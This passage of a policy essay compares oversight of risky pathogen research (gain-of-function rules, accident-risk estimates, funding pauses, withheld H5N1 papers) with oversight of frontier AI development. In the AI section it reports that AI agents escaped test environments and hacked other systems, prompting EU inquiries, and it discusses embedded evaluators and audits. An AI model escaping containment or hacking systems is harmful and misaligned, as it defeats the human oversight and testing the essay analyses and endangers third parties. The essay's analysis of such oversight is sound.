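In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted the results of an experiment with SARS-CoV-2. They had combined an early strain with the Omicron variant's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. In a breed of mouse unusually vulnerable to the virus, the hybrid killed 80 per cent of the animals, while Omicron killed none and the early strain killed all. Critics said that the scientists had made Omicron deadlier, while the university said that they had made the early strain less deadly.

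The university said it did not send the work to NIAID because it had paid for the experiment itself, and its NIAID grants had supported only tools and techniques the scientists used. Its own biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission had approved the work. A NIAID official told reporters that the grant applications had not described this experiment and that the institute would have wanted to discuss it beforehand. P3CO reviews took place before the government funded a proposal, so scientists who thought of an experiment later could easily bypass review without meaning to.

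The other rules did not cover the experiment either. SARS-CoV-2 was not among the 15 agents on the DURC list. In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had added certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the older SARS virus to the select agent list, after an institution voluntarily told the agency about planned research. But as GAO explains, the Boston hybrid came from two strains of SARS-CoV-2, so that entry did not apply. The CDC had left SARS-CoV-2 itself off the list because listing it would have required hospitals to report each time they found it in a patient's sample. The law allows emergency exemptions from such duties, but for no more than 60 days, and the pandemic had lasted more than two years.

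This was probably not a near-catastrophe, since the early strain had already spread around the world and the hybrid was less lethal than that strain in the same mice. But the gap in the rules would have been the same for a much worse virus.

The government's biosecurity advisory board was already reviewing the rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) report that in January 2023 the board voted unanimously to extend federal review to less dangerous pathogens, including ones like the coronavirus, and to end the exemptions for vaccine development and surveillance. These were among 13 draft recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. The board sent the final recommendations to the health secretary that March.

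The 2024 policy adopted part of this programme. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reports that the policy would have sent more projects to special review than before, though fewer than an earlier proposal that scientists feared would delay work on cold viruses and herpesviruses. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Cicero, all longstanding advocates of tighter control, called the 2024 policy the "clearest set of rules in the world" for such research, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024). Universities spent a year preparing for it, but on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Nobody knows, therefore, whether it would have worked better than P3CO.

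### Researchers, funders and private money

The 2014 policy relied on scientists to report their own work. They know more about an experiment than anyone else, but they also want to do it, and reporting it means paperwork and perhaps months of delay. Most will report an obvious danger, but in doubtful cases a scientist who sincerely believes a project is safe will see no reason to ask for a second opinion. The institution can give one only if it knows about the work, and it gains money and prestige from successful grants. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, which at least lets outsiders see how a committee reached its decision.

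A scientist may also fail to foresee the danger, as the Australian mousepox researchers did. Issues in Science and Technology (2025) criticises American rules for concentrating on the start of research and on materials such as pathogens, as if risk were easy to spot and stayed the same. Some dangerous work now happens on laptops, and data can easily cross borders. A second review when results change the risk would help, though somebody in the laboratory would still have to recognise the change and report it.

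P3CO moved the first decision from the scientist to the funder, which has a different conflict of interest, because an agency that has spent years arguing for a line of research is poorly placed to notice that it has become too dangerous. NIAID decided which flu research the country needed, which proposals to refer and whether to follow the advice it received. HHS officials told GAO that the National Security Council had concluded that only the funding agency could award money or impose conditions. But there is no sign that NIAID abused this position, and GAO found that it had added the recommended conditions to both projects it funded after review.

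An independent board avoids that conflict but gives up some expertise, because many of the people who know most about flu transmission depend on NIAID for funding. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would create a nine-member board. One criticism, published in Issues in Science and Technology, is that only one member would have a background in biosafety. Under the July 2026 policy, a new independent body reviews potentially dangerous projects.

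Privately funded work could escape all of this. P3CO applied only to applications for HHS money. An institution that accepted federal money for life sciences had to apply the DURC rules to all its work with the listed agents, including privately funded work. A company with no federal grants fell under neither policy, and HHS might not know that its laboratory existed unless it used a select agent. White House officials told GAO that they had written the rules for federally funded research because they understood that the government paid for most work on enhanced pathogens, but when asked, they could not say how much was privately funded.

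### From thousands of deaths a year to one accident in 33 billion years

Even an impartial reviewer needs some idea of how likely an accident is. P3CO required reviewers to compare risks with benefits but gave them no standard way to calculate either. At the time of the 2014 pause, two sides in the debate published risk estimates for research that makes flu viruses spread between ferrets, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

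*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) used the record of American laboratories that handled select agents. They had four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. Simple models of flu gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two probabilities gives each laboratory a yearly chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of starting a pandemic.

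They then estimated the death toll. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, which was about 7 billion when they made the estimate. They assumed that the virus would kill between 1 per cent of those infected, if it had become much milder, and 60 per cent, the approximate death rate among confirmed human cases of H5N1. These inputs give between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. The article gives the range as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower number is probably a misprint for 20 million, because only 20 million fits the final result.

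That result was an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. At the low end, 9,999 of every 10,000 laboratory-years would pass without a pandemic, and a pandemic in the remaining one would kill about 20 million people. A second set of records, from NIAID laboratories, showed about one infection per 100 years of full-time work. Those records led to a higher estimate of 10,000 to more than 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

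In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied that these figures described average laboratories and left out the precautions in his own. His staff worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets, worked in pairs when handling animals, and were vaccinated against the virus they were studying. After a possible exposure, they would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine.

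He began with the same records but noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus. He therefore put the starting risk at less than one infection in 70,000 person-years. He divided this by 10 for the cabinets, training and other safeguards, then reduced it by 65 per cent for the vaccine and by 80 per cent for the drugs. With ten people in the laboratory, the result was less than one infection in a million years.

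Next he divided the 5 to 60 per cent chance of wider spread by 100, because a vaccinated and treated person should give off less virus. He divided by 100 again for quarantine, which would leave a worker with at most one contact instead of about 100, and by 2 because he expected the ferret virus to spread less well in people. On these figures, an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

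The table breaks down the difference between the two estimates. Each number is the factor by which a step in Fouchier's calculation lowers the risk for a laboratory of ten people.

| Step | Reduction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one viral infection instead of four infections of all kinds | 4 | Accident records |
| Counting ten workers instead of an average laboratory's 34 | 3.4 | Accident records |
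| Cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | Studies of flu patients and their contacts |
| Less virus given off | 100 | Assumption informed by studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Estimated number of contacts |
| Weaker spread in people than pandemic flu | 2 | Assumption |
| All steps together | about 40 million | |

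Together, the reductions for safeguards, virus given off and quarantine account for a factor of 100,000. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 for safeguards arbitrary and said no data supported the factor of 100 for quarantine. On the evidence they cited, vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker only about 5 to 8 times less infectious, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time.

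They also rejected Fouchier's starting point. When investigators see no accidents in *n* laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate a clean record would occur by luck about 5 per cent of the time. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is 0.15 per cent, not much below their original figure of 0.2 per cent. Viruses had also infected laboratory workers in other countries. Many of the workers in the American records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier counted some of those benefits twice.

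More seriously, his safeguards can fail together. Drugs, quarantine and most of the reduction in virus shedding depend on somebody noticing the exposure. His calculation has them cut the risk by 5 × 100 × 100, or 50,000 times. But if 1 per cent of infections go unnoticed, these measures can't cut the total risk by more than about 100 times, however well they work in the other cases. This alone would change 33 billion years to about 66 million. If half of infections go unnoticed, it becomes about 1.3 million years. A rate that high is plausible, since a review cited by Lipsitch and Inglesby found that nobody could identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections.

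Accidents can also happen outside the well-protected laboratory, where its airtight cabinets don't protect the people who open its packages. In three incidents that the CDC reported in 2014, its staff sent out dangerous material that they wrongly believed was harmless.

Fouchier was right that a reviewer should judge the actual laboratory instead of an average one, and his critics accepted that better containment deserves some credit. He also had good reason to doubt the high end of their range, since mild cases of H5N1 may go unrecorded and the true death rate may be well below 60 per cent. But his argument that viruses adapted to ferrets may be mild in people also weakens the case for making them. If only one in four such viruses were dangerous to people, the risk would be a quarter as large, but three in four warnings based on the experiments would be about strains that are not dangerous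 to people.

A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which NIH commissioned, was much closer to the critics' estimate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* quotes Gryphon's figure of a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent estimated chance each year that accidents in all such American research would cause a pandemic. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, but neither of the earlier calculations included it.

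A small risk also adds up if many laboratories take it. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each had a yearly risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be between 4 and 34 per cent. On Fouchier's figures, it would be about one in 80 million. A panel that believed the higher estimates would reject nearly every proposal, while one that believed Fouchier's would have no safety reason to reject any. P3CO never published how its reviewers estimated risk, so nobody can tell which estimates were closer to theirs.

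### Reviewing AI models after training

An AI company proposes the work, assesses the danger, pays for the training itself rather than applying for a grant, and decides whether to continue. It therefore has all the conflicts of interest that in biology are spread among scientists, universities and funders. A biology panel can prevent scientists from creating a virus, but outside experts have usually tested AI models only after training, when they can at best limit who uses them.

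Experts could still review a training plan beforehand. They could ask how capable the company expects the model to be, how it will protect the weights and what result would make it stop training. As with the ferret experiments, their judgment would depend on a forecast, so they would need to review the work again during training.

Two leading developers have begun to let outsiders watch more of their work. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

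The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

People who work inside a company can see warning signs before a model is finished, unlike a tester who receives it a week before launch. They are also harder to mislead with a selective account. But the arrangement is weaker than bank examination, because an examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank. METR has no such powers and depends on the company's continued willingness to let it in. Its main sanction is publication, which may be strong while customers and governments are paying attention. P3CO's reviewers could also only give advice, but they gave it before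 the money was spent.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its own safety policy, such as by running the tests it promised and acting on the results. That would catch careless or dishonest companies, but not a company that follows a weak policy. A year is also a long time in this field. If a model's ability doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in that time.

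The European Union's AI Act may leave a gap because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption became important after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. The same article says some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the Act. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

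The lawyers' reading is plausible, but parts of the Act weigh against it. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into somebody else's computer is arguably operating in those conditions. The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce dangers that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. The exemption is likely to be strongest for a model that a company trains for its own researchers and never sells, even if that model is more capable than anything on the market.

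## Pauses and funding bans

A government that can't work out how risky an experiment is can still refuse to pay for it or ask the scientists to stop. These options are most tempting when the danger comes from the result the scientists want, because better containment doesn't make that result less dangerous. Flu researchers and American officials have halted work of this kind four times since 2012. Getting scientists to comply was fairly easy, but it was much harder to specify which experiments had to stop.

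### Sixty days that became a year

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. They would stop making H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals and stop experimenting with the ones they already had, but would keep testing naturally occurring viruses. The pause lasted a year. According to Yandell, it ended in January 2013, a month before the US government published new rules for such work. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, report that some researchers had returned to the laboratory by then and that some advocates of tougher oversight were still unhappy.

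No breach of the moratorium came to light. The signatories were the researchers who did the experiments, and few other laboratories had the skill and containment to do them. Secretly continuing the work would also have gained them little, because academic scientists get credit mainly for what they publish. But the pause didn't change the researchers' minds about the work. In August 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and colleagues announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu, which had begun infecting people in China that spring.

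In March 2023, an open letter similarly asked AI developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but few of them ran a leading laboratory, and no leading developer paused. Elon Musk, who signed, launched an AI company within months. The flu researchers could keep their promise because the work they agreed to stop was their own and no customers were waiting for it.

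### The funding pause of 2014

The US government paid for much of these scientists' work, so it could restrain them more firmly than their own promises did. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, it paused funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air.

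NIH identified 21 projects affected by the pause and later exempted ten, five on flu and five on MERS. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so some scientists adapted the virus to mice to test drugs and vaccines. The pause covered this work because it made the virus more dangerous to a mammal, though not obviously more dangerous to people. The exemptions suggest that officials thought almost half the projects they had stopped were worth continuing. A critic could fairly add that NIH was exempting its own grantees.

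The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH added a review step for such grants (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). The White House had also asked privately funded scientists to stop, but it had no good way to check whether they did.

### Executive Order 14292 and the tuberculosis grants

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which cancelled the oversight policy due to start the next day. It also required agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy and took 441. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts worried that its vague wording would cover research with low risks and high benefits.

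In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH first asked scientists to review their own projects and find safe ways to halt any that might qualify as dangerous. A second notice followed in June. According to the University of Maine's summary for its researchers, NIH would terminate dangerous projects run by foreign institutions in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend all other dangerous projects. The policy also applied to unfunded collaborations.

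By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis (TB) and HIV, counted at least 22 on TB. It also reported that NIH, in a letter to the White House, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. A year later, 40 awards were still suspended, about half of them on TB, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) in the journal Science. Some of the non-TB projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and used no pathogens.

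TB is a strange target for a rule about pandemics because it spreads slowly, is already found everywhere, and can usually be cured with antibiotics. It kills about 1.3 million people a year, by Treatment Action Group's figures. NIH had flagged twelve of the suspended TB awards because they might make the bacterium resistant to drugs. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let TB resist antibiotics, survive treatment or hide from the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the organism. The group is an advocacy organization defending its field, but a rule that is based on outcomes and sets no minimum size for them would probably catch this sort of work.

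People inside NIH also disagreed about the list. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, added nearly a dozen TB studies that the agency's reviewers had judged safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a social media post giving NIH's account. According to the post, staff at NIAID, NIH's infectious-disease institute, had been told to list every project that could potentially meet the definition, but they "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones actually did, so Memoli ordered them to send the full list for a temporary pause.

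Both accounts can be true. Pausing a broad set of projects makes sense if the pause is short and someone soon clears the harmless ones. But NIH had no review body to do that, and the temporary pause was still in force a year later.

The lack of a second look could cause many deaths. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, reviewers flagged 8 dangerous projects and about 500 harmless ones. Suppose each dangerous project carries 2,000 expected deaths a year, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. Stopping all the flagged projects for a year then prevents 16,000 expected deaths. But the stop might also delay a drug that would cut TB deaths by a tenth, and a year's delay would mean 130,000 more deaths. If the chance of that delay is greater than about one in eight, the stop does more harm than good. On the high estimate of 1.4 million deaths per project, the stop prevents about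 11 million expected deaths and is easily worthwhile. On either estimate, officials would do better to keep the 8 dangerous projects stopped and release the 500 harmless ones.

### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The policy dated 20 July 2026 turned the suspension into a standing ban on federal funding and added the missing second review. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by two conditions, not by a list of germs. The first condition is that the project leads to one of seven outcomes. It might make a biological agent more harmful, defeat immunity or a vaccine against it, or make it resist treatment or escape detection. It might make the agent hardier or better at spreading, change which species or tissues it infects, or make people, animals or plants more susceptible to it. The last outcome is recreating an agent that has died out, such as the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic.

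The second condition is that the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The US government's examples are a surge of patients that impairs the health system and trade losses from a disease of crops or livestock. This condition should exempt a student who makes a harmless laboratory bacterium resistant to an antibiotic.

Research meets the first condition if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. Fouchier and Kawaoka sought transmissibility, so their ferret experiments would have met it even if they had failed. The Australian mousepox researchers sought a contraceptive but created a virus that killed vaccinated mice, and they would have had to stop and report it if the second condition also applied. A regulator therefore doesn't have to decide whether a scientist intended a result or only foresaw it.

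The probability of the outcome still matters when nobody is seeking it. The policy implies three levels.

| Chance of a listed outcome with serious consequences | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Technically possible, but highly unlikely | Allowed without special review |
| Non-trivial ("potential" DGOF) | Allowed only after independent review |
| Substantial, or the outcome is the aim | Prohibited |

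An experiment with a 30 per cent chance of making a pandemic virus could have escaped review under P3CO. It would now at least go to review, because a 30 per cent chance is clearly not trivial. But the policy does not define "substantial", so it sets no numerical threshold between work that needs review and work that is forbidden.

Scientists whose work might qualify must write a risk mitigation plan, which is where the policy differs most from its predecessors. The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. Locks, training and cybersecurity supplement those changes but can't replace them. Under the older rules, a laboratory could sometimes continue a dangerous experiment by containing it better. Now Fouchier's airtight cabinets, however good, would not make his project eligible for funding. In effect, these scientists can get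 funding only if they can separate the useful knowledge from the dangerous property.

The definition adds that a mitigation plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research", although elsewhere the policy allows potential DGOF research after review. This probably means that the plan should remove anything potentially dangerous from the research, but a university lawyer could reasonably read the wording as forbidding the project.

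### The review body and the penalties

A single review body for the whole government examines the doubtful projects, normally within 90 days. Its members must have no conflicts of interest and include specialists in microbiology, ethics and law enforcement. The government must publish their names, which HHS refused to do for its P3CO reviewers. According to Huxiu, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work.

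That is only partly right, because the funding agencies set the body up and it can only recommend, so the agency still decides. Before the policy came out, Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, noted that public oversight independent of the funding department would take an act of Congress. Still, overruling a published panel would embarrass an agency, especially since the body has to report on its recommendations every year.

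Every scientist who applies for federal life-sciences money must now state in writing whether the project could be dangerous. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A university must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss. A false statement on a $3 million grant might cost $9 million plus fines. Whistleblowers can bring such cases and keep a share of the money recovered.

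The five-year exclusion from funding is an even bigger threat to a large university. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal life-sciences money, and its lawyers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a borderline project leads to exclusion. The expected loss is $1 million, more than many such projects bring in over a year. An administrator could sensibly drop the project without thinking it dangerous. Scientists can also lose funding for failing to recognise that an unexpected result is dangerous, so having made an honest mistake may not protect them.

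### Computer models and private money

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even when a scientist uses software to design a new pathogen, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. It applies once somebody proposes to build the design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the government will only convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI overlap. One reason for restraint is that a computer file cannot infect anyone, and another is that the same models help to design medicines. But the policy lists an "information hazard" among the serious consequences it is meant to prevent, and a working design for a pathogen is an information hazard. As AI models get better at biology, more of the difficult work will move to the design stage, which the ban leaves out.

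The policy also doesn't ban privately funded work, but it covers some of it indirectly. A university that takes federal life-sciences money must check all its research against the definitions and report dangerous private projects to its main federal funder once a year. Boston University would have had to assess its hybrid coronavirus even though it paid for the experiment itself. If the hybrid met the definition, the university would have had to report it, though perhaps only after the experiment was over. Companies and institutes with no federal funding are encouraged, but not required, to follow the policy, and ignoring it may count against them if they ever apply for such funding.

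### The autumn deadlines

The review body was due by 18 October 2026, 90 days after the policy's date, and guidance for universities by 17 November, 120 days after it. Huxiu gives 26 October for the review body, which fits a count from the policy's public release on 28 July. It is unclear whether the government met either deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy under future changes and advised researchers to watch for guidance. Its entries run only to 16 November, the day before the guidance was due, so it does not show that the guidance was late. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to appoint their own review panels.

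The delay most affects scientists whose work NIH has already stopped. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps their projects paused until the guidance and the review body both exist. Even if both were ready on time, a TB researcher suspended in July 2025 would have waited 16 months, and review could add three more. The new category is also spreading to other funders. The National Science Foundation's draft grant rules replace "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function", according to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biology societies.

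### Too loose or too strict

Bhattacharya (2026) defends the ban in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, arguing that such research can endanger American lives and national security. On the policy's web page, the US government adds that the policy replaces several "complex and subjective policies" with one clear standard and will restore public trust.

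There are better arguments for a flat ban. It doesn't depend on anybody's estimate of the chance of an accident, on which Fouchier and his critics never came close to agreeing. It also removes the temptation for a funder to approve work it has championed for years. If a laboratory never makes the virus, nobody can steal it, leak it or copy the method.

All this depends on the ban being flat, and a footnote makes it less so. According to the footnote, some research will help to develop medical countermeasures, and officials should weigh that benefit against the possible harm. To decide what the ban covers, officials therefore have to do the weighing it was supposed to avoid.

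Lipsitch told Reardon that the "error bars" for how officials could apply the policy run from "too permissive to too restrictive". The footnote's wording could support either extreme with little stretching. A strict official could forbid a scientist to grow TB in an antibiotic to see which mutations protect it, since that produces a resistant strain of a disease that kills more than a million people a year. A lenient official could approve a new ferret experiment because it might help vaccine makers.

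Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill" on anything to do with infectious disease. Motive is hard to prove, and the government denies wanting to impede basic research. Her stronger objection, which Huxiu relays, is that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. The policy partly allows for this by exempting outcomes that experts consider highly unlikely, but a scientist who guesses wrong still faces the penalties.

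The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the broad categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News that the United States should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe, "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting" it. This seems right for TB, because the bacterium is already widespread and its danger in the laboratory is mainly to the staff, whom good containment protects. The argument is weaker for a virus built to spread between mammals, because research in even a perfectly safe laboratory still produces the instructions for making the virus. The government could address Segal's complaint much more easily if it set a minimum level of danger below which the seven outcomes don't count.

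### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with very little to stop it.

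Nobody can make a mirror cell yet, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists thought the ability was at least a decade away. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves. They warned in *Science* that nobody should try to make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms because it counts this under its first outcome, making an agent more harmful. According to Huxiu, no government has yet passed a law against creating them, and some scientists think a ban is premature.

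This halt required scientists to give up less than the flu moratorium did. No laboratory had to destroy a virus or abandon a result. The main practical benefit is also available without the organism. Mirror-image molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can build small ones without any living cell. The 38 scientists wanted that work to continue. People find it easier to give up a dangerous technology when something else can do most of its job, as with peaceful nuclear explosions.

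The difficulty will come with the intermediate steps towards a mirror cell. Cells make proteins with a molecular machine called a ribosome. A mirror ribosome could make long mirror proteins cheaply, which drug companies would like, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Scientists who are happy to forgo the cell may be much less willing to forgo the ribosome. Those who call a ban premature are right that the evidence is limited, since the danger has so far only been inferred from what biologists know of ordinary life. But if regulators wait for better evidence, careers and companies will already depend on the answer, and getting that evidence might require building part of a mirror cell.

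### Where stopped work might go

If American scientists stop, others may continue the research. In July 2025, ASM (2025) and 39 other organisations warned NIH that the suspensions could drive researchers out of their fields and let other countries take the lead in biosecurity. The warning came from people with grants at stake, and good figures on whether it is coming true are lacking. The earlier pause didn't end research on airborne bird flu, which 14 laboratories were studying in 2017, the pause's last year. But that count doesn't show whether any of them had taken over work that Americans had stopped.

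A ban can increase the total risk even if most of the work disappears. Suppose it closes ten American laboratories, each carrying one unit of risk, and three open in places where accidents are four times as likely. The total rises from 10 units to 12. If only two open, it falls to 8. The United States can at least avoid funding the relocated work, and the 2026 policy does this by cutting off funding for research in countries of concern and requiring adequate oversight elsewhere. A laboratory abroad would then need another source of money, as well as expensive containment and people with rare skills. That makes moving abroad much harder for a virologist than for an AI developer, who can rent computers in another country.

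Private money seems unlikely to replace federal funding for the ferret experiments, because a company can't easily sell knowledge of how a flu virus might start a pandemic. But companies routinely grow viruses in the presence of a new antiviral to see how resistance develops, and American drug regulators expect to see the results. A university scientist doing the same experiment on a federal grant might have to submit it to the review body first, or might be forbidden to do it. The ban may therefore shift research on drug resistance from universities to companies more than it reduces it.

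The annual reports from universities could provide the first regular figures on privately funded work of this kind, but they will not cover companies that take no federal money. The government will also treat the reports as confidential business information where it sees fit.

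## Withholding results, data and model weights

A funding ban cannot undo a dangerous discovery, but the scientists who made it, or their government, can still try to keep the details from spreading. This works only if few people know the details, others are unlikely to rediscover them soon, and those defending against the danger can manage without the full information.

The number of people who know a secret matters because any one of them can give it away. If each of 20 people has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the secret has a 37 per cent chance of lasting five years. With 200 people, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

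Even a well-kept secret only delays attackers, and it may delay defenders too. Suppose attackers could use a published result at once, while defenders would need three years to turn it into a vaccine. Publication would then leave the public exposed for three years. Now suppose the scientists keep the result secret, and another laboratory publishes the same discovery two years later. If the vaccine makers could not start until then, the public would still be exposed for three years. Secrecy helps only if it delays attackers more than defenders. If the scientists could tell only the vaccine makers, the exposure would fall to one year.

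### The H5N1 papers

Fouchier announced his ferret results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to the journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December all 23 members of the US biosecurity advisory board voted to ask the journals to print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

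The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*), so the government could only pass on a request. The journals and the scientists agreed, but *Science* insisted that the government first produce a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

Nobody managed to write a workable plan for sharing the withheld details. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 people, who read the full and redacted H5N1 papers under tight security. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their report. They saw no practical way to send the details to laboratories around the world and keep them confidential. Some observed that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing because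 the methods weren't new. Health officials also wanted to know the mutations for surveillance. The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers.

The argument that knowledgeable scientists could work out the redacted details is stronger for rival virologists than for terrorists, since missing details do slow down readers who can't work them out. But the redaction would also have slowed down the people who most needed the details, the flu laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating.

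The board met again in March to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought that neither paper's mutations produced a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's did, and doubted that existing surveillance could detect a fast-spreading virus in time for knowledge of the mutations to be much use.

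These experts had read the same manuscript and disagreed about what the virus could do, so the vote is weak evidence that the details were harmless. Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical reason for the reversal. He said there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency was willing to run one.

### The Dutch export licence

The dispute surprised the Dutch government, which had no law for vetting scientific papers. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many officials wanted to block publication, and export control was their only tool. A 2009 European Union regulation restricts exports that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The government decided that sending the paper to an American journal was an export. Fouchier at first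 refused to apply for a licence, but he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012.

The regulation exempts fundamental research, and Fouchier said his work qualified. At other times he described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which sounds like applied research.

His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, sued the government over the licence requirement. A court in Haarlem upheld the requirement in September 2013, but an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015 because the centre had already received the licence and so had no case. The appeal court therefore did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. That August, Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, still found the legal basis unclear. He told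 Arms Control Law that most people assumed the requirement still stood, and that a scientist who objected would have to sue before applying.

The European Society for Virology (ESV 2015) blames the licence for a seven-week delay. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. Some of that gap may be due to the changes the American board wanted.

Export law is poorly suited to published knowledge because it applies at a border. Fouchier might not have needed a licence to publish in a Dutch journal, even though foreign readers could have downloaded the paper within minutes.

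### A botulinum sequence with an expiry condition

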